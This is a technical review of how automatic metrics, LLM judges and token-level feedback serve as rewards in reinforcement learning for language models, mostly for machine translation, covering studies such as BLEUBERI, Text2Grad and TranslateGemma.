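Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared rubric-based rewards with rewards from judges that gave a single overall rating. Models trained with their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a medical test, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which may explain part of its larger gain. The rubrics helped smaller judges in particular, and made results depend less on the judge's size.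 The choice of judge still matters, though. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changed the trained policy even when the rubric stayed the same.

| Score | Reference | Cost | Known blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Required | Negligible | Good answers in other words; reversed meanings |
| COMET, xCOMET, MetricX | Optional in some versions | Low to moderate | Wrong names; in reference-free use, a bias against length |
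| CometKiwi | None | Low | Literal idioms; a bias against length |
| PrefBERT | Required | Low | Whatever the reference leaves out |
| LLM judge | Optional | Often high | Bias towards long answers and towards its own output |
| LLM judge with rubric | Optional, but needs criteria | Often high | Whatever the rubric leaves out; results vary with the judge |

### Metrics and reward models as one subject

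Researchers who train chatbots do most of the work on reward models, while researchers who study evaluation develop COMET and similar metrics. Gehrmann argues that both groups study the same thing but rarely read each other's work. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10% of citations were between the two fields.

Gehrmann ran two small experiments to show the drawbacks of this separation. One used the hard part of RewardBench-M, a benchmark where a model must pick the translation that people rated higher. Its creators had tested large language models but no translation metric. Gehrmann added a 2022 version of CometKiwi with 550 million parameters and compared it with the two best language models. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

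| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi did best on translations into Chinese and came within a point of the best result on translations into German, although Aya Expanse is nearly 60 times as large. It came last on translations into English, and trailed by at least 17 points on translations from Chinese. All the results are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test pairs per direction. With so few pairs, CometKiwi's six-point lead into Chinese could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a small metric is worth including in the comparison, but not that it is the better choice for every language pair.

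The other experiment tested how well LLMs judge whether an article supports the claims in its summary. Gehrmann gave several LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the instructions that human raters had followed for a dataset called SEAHORSE. On 7,793 summaries, the LLMs' answers correlated with the human labels at 0.42 to 0.50. A metric trained on SEAHORSE data reached 0.59.

That metric had an advantage because it could learn the habits of the dataset's raters. The raters agreed only 73% of the time, and the LLM judges matched the labels 70% to 74% of the time, so the judges may have been about as close to the labels as another person would be. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other 89% of the time, which suggests that they share some mistakes. A developer who already has human ratings for the exact task therefore has good reason to train a metric on them. Gehrmann still opposes merging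 the two fields completely, because a few shared benchmarks could then determine what developers optimise.

### When word overlap is enough

The experiments of 2016 and 2017 gave developers little reason to keep training on BLEU. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried it again in *BLEUBERI*, using GRPO to train modern models to follow general instructions. They first measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the response preferred by a user of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. On about 900 pairs of responses, BLEU with five references from strong language models did so 74.2% of the time. The figure was 76.7% for a reward model with eight billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response.

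BLEU can work well as a reward because a good reference contains the right facts in the requested format. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The response with the higher BLEU score matched the reference's figure of 6.1 billion and its two language headings, while the other response gave a wrong figure.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 prompts. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

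| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT for the same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model on two of the three language models and slightly beat it on the third. The random reward did little or nothing for the Qwen models, so their gains came from BLEU's scores. BLEU's fastest implementation also took about a fiftieth of the reward model's time per response. But supervised training on the same references worked about as well when it ran for the same number of steps.

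Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second reader preferred the other model's response in the remaining 47.5%.

The result depends heavily on the references. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 with the dataset's original references, a mixture of answers from humans and strong language models. It reached 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely above the starting model. Gemini writes well, but its references were probably too long. In the Chatbot Arena test, they were 4.5 times as long as the responses. At that ratio, BLEU's brevity penalty alone multiplies the score by $e^{1-4.5}$, or about 0.03,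 so small differences in length can outweigh differences in content.

The choice of prompts also mattered. The original-reference result came from training on the prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU. When trained instead on the prompts where its BLEU was highest, the model scored 33.4, slightly worse than before training. BLEU also agreed poorly with users on maths and reasoning, where correct answers can be written in very different ways.

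Li and colleagues found overlap with references much less useful for long answers. They compared PrefBERT with ROUGE-L, with BERTScore, which matches word vectors instead of the words themselves, and with a three-billion-parameter reward model that uses no references. GPT-4 and four of the authors rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the four authors did not know which model had written which answer.

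| Reward for the 3B model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the models trained on the two older metrics below the starting model. The human readers did not, and they rated the PrefBERT model only 0.05 points above the ROUGE-L model. PrefBERT had a clearer lead in the share of answers rated 4 or 5, at 51%, compared with 42% for ROUGE-L and 38% for the starting model. Training with the larger reward model mainly made the answers longer, which GPT-4 rated highly but the human readers disliked.

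The two studies' results probably differ more because of their references and starting models than because of their metrics. Chang and colleagues also trained on BERTScore, with five references per prompt, and reached 44.2, close to the 45.3 they got with BLEU. Their Qwen models had not been instruction-tuned, so moving towards the content and layout of good answers helped them a lot. The BLEU-trained 7B model still scored well below the developer's instruction-tuned version, which reached 51.2. Li and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, and some of their references came from Reddit or an older OpenAI model. Rewarding a model for resembling a reference can hold it back if its own answers are already better than the reference.

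### How fluency can improve without being scored

For many languages, no available LLM judge writes well. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge's scores can still be used for training in Norwegian. The policy, NorMistral 11B, was pretrained on large amounts of Norwegian text and then given brief supervised training on 1,000 English conversations. It wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt, and the judge, Mistral Nemo 12B, graded them for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not for fluency. The judge also had a good English answer to the same prompt for reference.

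Five native speakers compared the fluency of this policy with that of two other models on 100 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, the policy won 91.8% of its comparisons with the model that served as its judge. It won 67.5% against a version of NorMistral given supervised training on the same dataset, with machine-translated answers.

This is because the policy learned only from its own texts, which the judge only scored. Almost all of NorMistral's answers were already fluent, so training reinforced fluent Norwegian whichever answers the judge scored highly. Supervised training instead taught the other version the slightly unnatural phrasing of a translation system.

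An automatic fluency score rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 steps of training. The English conversations had left the policy with a tendency to answer in English, and the score rose because the policy learned to keep to Norwegian, not because its Norwegian improved.

Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges, whose fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2. All eight policies scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and the correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was only 0.067. This wider comparison relies on the automatic scorer, which they built from the same NorMistral model as the policies. Its scores matched the native speakers' preferences in 85.5% of the cases where the speakers had one. The method preserves fluency that the policy already has, so it would not help a model that never learned to write good Norwegian. The judge must also understand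 the language well enough to grade the content.

### What a reward needs that a leaderboard metric does not

Leaderboards average a metric over hundreds of texts, whereas a reward has to score each one. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single sentences. LLM judges can show a similar gap. One of the studies reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that some judges ranked systems very well, but scores for individual outputs had a low to moderate correlation with human ratings.

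A reward also has to distinguish between a model's answers to the same prompt, which tend to be very similar. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* found that metrics agreed less with people when comparing translations of the same source than when scoring a mixed collection. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested metrics on translations of ancient Greek medical texts. BERTScore correlated with expert ratings at 0.85 on a text whose translations ranged from good to very bad, but no metric correlated significantly on another text, where nearly all the translations were good. A metric may therefore become less useful as the policy improves.

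Judges that score one answer at a time often give several answers the same top mark, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer has the same score. Rubrics can also produce ties. For example, a rubric with seven equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allows only eight different scores. Yang and colleagues measured how often various scorers ordered pairs of translations correctly, counting a tie as a possible order.

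| Scorer | Average accuracy (%) | Idioms, slang and specialist terms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.0 | 44.7 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 60.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one translation at a time | 56.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole group at once | 70.1 | 88.9 |

Showing Gemini the whole group helped most on difficult language, where a plausible mistake is easier to spot beside a correct translation. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that an expert's translation is always better than a weaker model's best attempt, which is not certain. Gemini would be too slow and expensive to use throughout training, so Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to compare a group, rank it and assign scores. A policy trained on those scores gained an average of 7.5 BLEURT points over its supervised starting point across seven languages. *COMET-poly* (2025) similarly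 extends COMET to take other translations of the same sentence into account.

Putting the outputs in the right order is still not enough if their scores are nearly equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two outputs that the policy draws independently for the same prompt. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound on the time is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore teach more slowly than a less accurate one that spreads the outputs further apart. The proof assumes exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters supported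 the conclusion. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is only a partial remedy, because it enlarges the metric's noise as well.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the metric. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward can separate one model's outputs well and another's hardly at all, so the best reward for one model may be a poor choice for another. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, training with the same translation reward model raised Qwen3-8B's BLEU score from 28.5 to 30.3 on one test and reduced Llama-3.1-8B's from 21.0 to zero, although they did not establish that variance caused the difference. A short trial run with each policy would probably have revealed this problem, but ranking metrics on other systems' translations would not have.

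## How does a score become feedback on individual words?

A single score for a sentence rewards or penalises all its words together. Feedback on individual words needs a scorer that locates the faults and a rule that turns each fault into a number. Ramos and colleagues (first posted November 2024, revised version published 2026) combined the two for machine translation, using xCOMET, the learned metric that marks error spans, as the scorer. Other researchers have taken word-level signals from classifiers, from models that correct mistakes, or from written critiques. Finer feedback has helped in several of these experiments, but mainly when it carried new information about where a text was good or bad, and splitting a crude score into smaller pieces did little.

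### From error spans to token rewards

The policy generates a translation, and xCOMET marks the faulty stretches as minor, major or critical errors. A severity map then turns each label into a reward. Ramos and colleagues chose 8 for a correct word, 4 for a word in a minor error, 2 for one in a major error and 1 for one in a critical error. Every token in a word gets that word's reward.

The worst translation in the opening example was "The doctor advised her not to take too much medicine". Suppose xCOMET marks "too much" as a major error and the policy writes "medicine" as two pieces. The table shows the rewards under this map and under one that copies common MQM weights.

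| Tokens | Label | Authors' map | MQM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, doctor, advised, her, not, to, take | Correct | 8 each | 0 each |
| too, much | Major error | 2 each | −5 each |
| medic, ine | Correct | 8 each | 0 each |

The token-level reward counts "too much" twice, whereas a human MQM annotator would count it as one major error. A long error span therefore weighs more than a short one of the same severity.

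With REINFORCE, training then minimises a token-level loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} r_t \, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This looks like the SFT loss, but the policy generates the text and each token has its own weight $r_t$. In the example, the update raises the probability of "doctor" with a weight of 8 and that of "much" with a weight of 2.

It may seem odd to push a wrong word up at all. A word with a low positive reward still loses ground on average, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. A network gives every possible token $k$ a raw score, which it then converts into a probability $\pi_k$. If only the token's own reward counts, the average change in that raw score is proportional to

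$$\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward at that position. Suppose the policy writes a correct word with probability 0.6 and a word in a major error with probability 0.4. The average reward is 5.6, so the correct word's raw score changes by 0.6 × 2.4, or +1.44, and the wrong word's by 0.4 × −3.6, or −1.44.

PPO uses the same rewards in its clipped objective, with a separate advantage for each token. That advantage usually includes the rewards of later tokens, because an early word can cause errors later in the sentence.

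### Did the translations improve?

Most of the experiments started from a version of NLLB, Meta's multilingual translation model, that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on human translations. The table gives scores on COMET-22, a reference-based metric that was not used as a reward.

| Training | English to German | German to English | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
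| SFT | 87.18 | 87.22 | 86.01 | 88.22 |
| BLEU, whole sentence | 87.31 | 87.26 | 86.04 | 88.22 |
| Partial BLEU, per token | 87.15 | 87.29 | 86.00 | 88.21 |
| xCOMET, whole sentence | 87.18 | 87.21 | 86.03 | 88.30 |
| xCOMET error spans, per token | 88.27 | 87.91 | 87.17 | 88.46 |

xCOMET's sentence score barely changed the model. Its error spans added between 0.2 and 1.1 points to that.

The comparison with partial BLEU helps to explain why. Partial BLEU scores the unfinished translation after every word and credits the word with the change:

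$$r_t = \text{BLEU}(y_{\le t}, y^*) - \text{BLEU}(y_{<t}, y^*).$$

These changes add up to the BLEU score of the finished translation, so the method divides the score among the words without adding any information about what is wrong. It left the model within 0.1 points of SFT in all four translation directions. Feedback on every word was therefore not enough by itself, and the benefit of the xCOMET spans probably came from the information in them.

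The benefit of token-level rewards also depended on the training algorithm. For English to French, they beat sentence-level rewards by 1.14 COMET-22 points under PPO but by only 0.13 under REINFORCE.

Ramos and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small general-purpose language model. Averaged over translation from English into German, Russian and Chinese, its COMET-22 score was 79.7 after SFT, 81.9 after sentence-level training and 82.9 after token-level training. Sentence-level reinforcement learning alone therefore achieved 2.2 points of the 3.2-point gain over SFT. For translation into English, token-level training scored only a quarter of a point higher than sentence-level training.

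The evaluation metrics COMET-22 and CometKiwi belong to the same family as xCOMET, which provides the reward, so they may miss the same errors. BLEURT, developed at Google, is more independent. On NLLB, its scores were also 0.4 to 1.1 points higher with token-level training, and BLEU rose in three of the four directions.

In contrast, chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, fell from 67.6 to 60.1 for English to French and from 67.9 to 61.2 for French to English. A drop of that size would normally mean much worse wording, yet BLEU rose in both directions. A run with the MQM weights had a similarly low chrF of 60.7 for English to French, although all its other scores stayed within 0.1 points of SFT. Different chrF settings between the runs seem a more likely cause than bad translations.

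Human ratings give token-level training less support than the learned metrics do. Two professional translators scored 200 English-German translations from 0 to 100.

| Translation | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level training | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token-level training | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both translators rated both kinds of reinforcement learning above SFT. One translator saw practically no difference between the two kinds, and the other rated sentence-level training 1.5 points higher. On the same language pair, token-level training scored more than a point higher than sentence-level training on COMET-22.

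Ramos and colleagues expected token-level training to help most with longer texts, where a single score covers more words. When they grouped the English-German sentences by length, token-level training's COMET-22 lead over sentence-level training was larger on the longer ones. The evidence for token-level over sentence-level training in translation comes mainly from automatic metrics such as COMET-22.

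They also report that the average reward rose more steadily during token-level training. That is useful to an engineer, but the two reward scales are not directly comparable, and a steadier rise in reward does not by itself mean better text.

### The choice of severity map

The gains depended heavily on the numbers in the map. For English to French, Ramos and colleagues compared five maps using the same xCOMET spans. SFT alone scored 86.01.

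| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Authors' map, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Correct or not | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only the severity map designed by Ramos and colleagues beat SFT, while the MQM weights gave no benefit as rewards. The researchers attribute the difference to their map's gradual steps between severities, since abrupt jumps in the reward can make learning unstable.

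Gradual steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the reversed version of the successful map also doubles at every step and brought no gain. The maps also differ in the gap between a correct word and a minor error, which is 4 in the successful map, 1 in the MQM weights and 20 in the reversed MQM weights. Unless the software rescales the rewards, a wider gap acts much like a higher learning rate, so the successful map may have worked simply because its updates were a suitable size. The test cannot separate the effects of the rewards' sign, spacing and scale, because it changed all three together, and it covered only one language pair.

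A map with only positive values might also reward length, because each extra correct token adds 8 points and even a token in a critical error adds 1. In the example, the rewards add up to 76 for the wrong translation and 80 for the correct one, "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine". A wordier wrong translation, "The doctor advised her that she should not take too much medicine", gets 92.

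Whether the model gains by adding words depends on how the software computes the advantage. If each token's advantage includes only its own reward, extra words bring no benefit, provided that the end-of-text token earns as much as a correct word. If the advantage also includes the rewards of later tokens, as it usually does in PPO, a model that ends the text gives up whatever further words would have earned. The MQM weights instead encourage short translations, because a word can lose reward but can't earn more than 0.

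PPO's clipping, which Ramos and colleagues credit with making training more stable, could slow a drift towards longer text but would not remove the incentive, because the smaller updates would still favour length. The BLEU scores are some indirect evidence against such a drift, since padding would lower BLEU's precision and the scores mostly rose. Comparing output lengths would test this more directly.

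### Rewards from classifiers, corrections and critiques

xCOMET learned to mark errors from translations that professionals had annotated, and few other kinds of writing have such data. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, used a classifier instead, a model that estimates the probability $P(c \mid y)$ that a text $y$ has a property $c$, such as positive sentiment. Their method, TOLE, rewards each token for the change it makes to that estimate:

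$$r_t = \sigma\big(P(c \mid y_{\le t}) - P(c \mid y_{<t})\big).$$

This uses the idea behind partial BLEU, but with a classifier in place of BLEU. The function $\sigma$ converts the change in the estimate to a positive number, which is 0.5 when the estimate doesn't change. In "The soup was cold but the staff made the evening wonderful", the estimate might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 at "cold" and rise from 0.4 to 0.9 at "wonderful". The two words would receive rewards of about 0.43 and 0.62, whereas a sentence-level reward of 0.9 would encourage both equally.

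TOLE's lead was largest on the hardest prompts, those that GPT-2 normally continued in a negative tone. It produced positive text 69.4% of the time, against 47.3% for the better of two sentence-level reinforcement learning methods. On neutral prompts the figures were 97.2% and 95.5%. Separate classifiers supplied the reward and scored the results, but both were trained on the same collection of film reviews. The sentence-level methods also differed from TOLE in ways other than the level of feedback. In a closer comparison, a version of TOLE with sentence-level rewards learned much more slowly.

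When trained on the classifier's raw scores, the policy adapted to the classifier's quirks, and its accuracy and the variety of its text both declined. TOLE therefore sorts the rewards into bands and adds random noise that keeps each reward within its band. The policy can still learn that one band is better than another, but the noise hides the differences within a band, which may reflect only the classifier's quirks.

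Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, took their signal from a model that corrects mistakes. They trained it to rewrite wrong solutions with as few edits as possible, using examples from the language model Claude 2. In their method, RLMEC, the rewriting model receives the question, a correct solution and the policy's attempt. It gives each token of the attempt a probability $P_t$, and the reward is

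$$r_t = \mathrm{clip}(P_t - 0.5,\ \alpha,\ \beta).$$

The rewriting model assigns a low probability to a token it would replace. For a wrong attempt, token scores are clipped to between $\alpha = -0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, so the policy is penalized for low-probability tokens and receives nothing for the others. For example, a wrong number with a probability of 0.05 would score −0.45, which is clipped to −0.1. For a correct attempt, the limits are 0 and 0.5, so the policy is rewarded for high-probability tokens and receives nothing for the others.

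With a 13-billion-parameter policy, RLMEC beat ordinary PPO by 4.0 points on average on question answering and 3.5 on mathematics. Little of this gain came from the token-level rewards. The policy also learned to imitate the corrected solutions, with extra weight on the changed tokens. When Chen and colleagues removed the token-level feedback, accuracy fell by less than a point on three of four tests and rose slightly on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. When they removed the imitation, accuracy on GSM8k fell from 58.2% to 7.4%. These tasks also have answers that a program can check. In prose, many words may suit the same position, so a rewriting model could give a good one a probability below 0.5.

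Text2Grad, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, introduced, starts from criticism in ordinary language. GPT-4o first explains what is good and bad about a text and then quotes the phrases responsible. A model with eight billion parameters learns to produce the same kind of critique and quotations, and serves as the scorer during training. Every token in a praised phrase earns +1, every token in a criticised phrase earns −1, and the rest earn 0. PPO then combines the rewards into an advantage for each token:

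$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\, d_k, \qquad d_k = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the token's reward, including the KL penalty, and $V_k$ is a second network's prediction of the reward still to come. The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ determine how quickly the influence of later tokens fades. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, a score given only at the end of a text counts at about 36% of its strength for a token 20 steps earlier, whereas a reward on the token itself counts in full. This fading is one argument for token-level feedback, though a developer can also avoid it by setting both values to 1, which usually makes the estimates noisier.

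The table compares Text2Grad with PPO trained on a single score per text. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (% passing tests) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per text | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, no written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

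The full method performed best on all three tasks, and it also beat PPO when Wang and colleagues used Mistral, a model from another developer, as the policy. The code result is the most reliable, because programs either pass their tests or fail. ROUGE-L has the weaknesses of word-overlap metrics, and AlpacaEval has those of LLM judges.

In the middle row's version, GPT-4o labelled phrases without first explaining its reasons, and the resulting policy did worse than ordinary PPO on code and general instructions. Labelling every token did even worse on summaries, with a ROUGE-L of 0.196 against SFT's 0.195. About 70% of tokens received a label, including many function words that had little to do with quality. Spans from human feedback gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, close to the full method's. As with partial BLEU, more detailed feedback did not make up for inaccuracy.

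### Noisy marks, slow scorers and missing words

The scorers often mark the wrong words. On a question-answering dataset, only 46% of the tokens that Text2Grad's scorer penalised were ones that GPT-4o had penalised, and the scorer caught only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had penalised. For code, where faults are easier to locate, the figures were 84% and 71%. Human annotators still accepted 82% of the scorer's critiques and spans for question answering. Both findings can be true because two careful readers may quote different phrases for the same fault. The difference matters little to someone reading the critique, but it matters in training because the marked words are the ones that become less likely.

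Wang and colleagues argue that false marks do more harm than missed errors, because a missed error only leaves a token without feedback, while a false mark can push the policy in the wrong direction. xCOMET's error spans are also predictions, and researchers are still trying to improve such error detection. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), for instance, selects the MQM categories that seem relevant to each translation before a model looks for errors.

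Detailed scoring also takes time and money. Text2Grad's training steps took 9% to 11% longer than those of PPO, which already used a reward model. GPT-4o's annotations for all three tasks cost about $73. The added computing is greater when detailed scoring replaces a word-overlap count, which needs almost none.

Some faults, such as omissions, do not belong to any word in the text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are in the summary. Penalising these phrases teaches the policy to avoid them rather than to add the missing point. A scorer that rates only the words in the output may also give full marks to every word of a fluent translation that omits a clause.

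Text missing from a translation has no token of its own to label, so the word-level labels used in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) mark the token just after the gap, or an extra marker at the end if the missing text belongs there. This suits a model that writes from left to right. If the policy writes "The doctor advised her to take the medicine" when the correct translation is "The doctor advised her not to take the medicine", its mistake was to write "to" where "not" should have come. A point missing from a summary or an essay could often have gone in several places, so there is no single token to penalize. A score for a longer passage can reflect such an omission, and systems such as Fine-Grained RLHF and Google's TranslateGemma combine feedback from more than one level.

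## How are word-level, sentence-level and whole-text scores combined?

Most systems that use scores at several levels add them up. They differ in how they rescale the scores, when they add them and how much weight they give each one. Google's TranslateGemma, released in January 2026, adds scores for whole translations to scores for individual words. In most of the language pairs tested, professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in its translations than in those of the model it was trained from. Google published no test of how much the combined rewards contributed to this improvement. Smaller experiments suggest that scoring each kind of fault separately can help, but that the weights are hard to set.

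### TranslateGemma's five rewards

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, built from Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 models. The Google Translate Research Team first trained them with SFT on human translations and translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then with reinforcement learning using five rewards.

| Reward | What it scores | Level | Rescaling |
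|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | Overall quality, without a reference | Whole output | 5 minus the score |
| AutoMQM | Translation errors, without a reference | Error spans | Standard MQM weights |
| ChrF | Character sequences shared with a reference | Whole output | Multiplied by 2 |
| Naturalness judge | Phrases a native speaker would not write | Spans | None reported |
| General reward model | Reasoning, following instructions, multilingual ability | Whole output | None reported |

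The training texts ran to as many as 512 tokens, so an output can be a single sentence or a passage. MetricX-24 scores translations from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). Subtracting the score from 5 makes higher numbers better and gives rewards from 5 for a perfect translation down to −20 for the worst. Doubling ChrF puts it on roughly the same scale as the other rewards.

AutoMQM is a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on human MQM annotations from WMT. The naturalness judge is the policy's own base model, prompted to mark unnatural phrases unless the source text was unnatural too. The general reward model came from Gemma 3's original training and presumably helps the policy keep its other abilities.

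### From five scores to one advantage per token

The training software turns the whole-output rewards into an advantage for the output and copies it to every token. It adds the token-level advantages, which come from the marked spans, and then normalises the totals over the batch, the set of outputs used for one update. In the usual form of this last step, the calculation is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{seq}} + A_{i,t}^{\text{tok}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{A_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

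where $A_i^{\text{seq}}$ is the advantage of output $i$, $A_{i,t}^{\text{tok}}$ is the extra advantage of its token $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals over all tokens in the batch.

Suppose the German source means "Take one tablet daily after eating", and the batch contains only two translations of six words each, with one token per word. "Take one tablet daily after feeding" has a sequence advantage of +1 and a penalty of 1 on "feeding". "Please take one tablet every day" has a sequence advantage of −1 because it leaves out the meal, but it has no word penalty because none of its words is wrong.

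| Words | Sequence advantage | Word penalty | Total | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take, one, tablet, daily, after | +1 each | 0 | +1 each | +1.14 each |
| feeding | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Please, take, one, tablet, every, day | −1 each | 0 | −1 each | −0.96 each |

The twelve totals have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The update makes the five good words in the first translation more likely and hardly changes "feeding". It makes every word in the second translation less likely, so the sequence-level part penalises an omission that the word-level part cannot mark.

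The size of one word's penalty also affects the other words' scores. If AutoMQM marked "feeding" as a major error, with the standard MQM weight of 5, the word's total would fall to −4, or −2.49 after normalisation. The words of the incomplete translation would then get only −0.40 each, because the software divides every total by the spread, which the large penalty widens. One word has far less influence in a real batch of many thousands of tokens, but a scorer that marked many major errors could still weaken the feedback about omissions.

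### Higher metric scores and mixed human ratings

The team compared the finished models with the original Gemma 3 models on a test set of 55 language pairs. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Size | MetricX, Gemma 3 | MetricX, TranslateGemma | COMET-22, Gemma 3 | COMET-22, TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 4.04 | 3.09 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 12B | 4.86 | 3.60 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 4B | 6.97 | 5.32 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

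MetricX scores improved by about a quarter at every model size, and the largest model improved in all 55 language pairs. This is weak evidence of better translation, because the team used MetricX-24 to select the best of 128 Gemini translations for the SFT data, to provide a reward, and to measure the result. COMET-22 was not a reward, so its smaller gains are more informative.

Professional translators also marked errors in translations of literary, news and social media texts in ten language pairs. The same person rated all three systems' versions of each document. The table gives MQM scores, where lower is better.

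| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
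| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma beat Gemma 3 in seven language pairs and matched it in the two with German as the target. It did worse from Japanese to English, which the team traced to mistranslated names; other kinds of error became less common. This decline is consistent with the finding by Kim and colleagues that even robust metrics such as MetricX-24 often fail to penalise a wrong name, but it does not prove that the rewards caused the decline.

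Metric scores and human ratings differed more for the smaller TranslateGemma, which has 12 billion parameters. It beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both MetricX and COMET-22, but the translators rated it worse in seven language pairs, equal in one and better in two. For translation into Serbian, its MetricX score was better than Gemma 3's (2.68 against 3.75), but its human MQM score was worse (15.8 against 10.4). The metric and the translators scored different texts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

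None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the combined rewards. The team published no scores for the models after SFT alone, or for models trained with only whole-output rewards or only span rewards. Much of the gain could have come from SFT on the selected Gemini translations.

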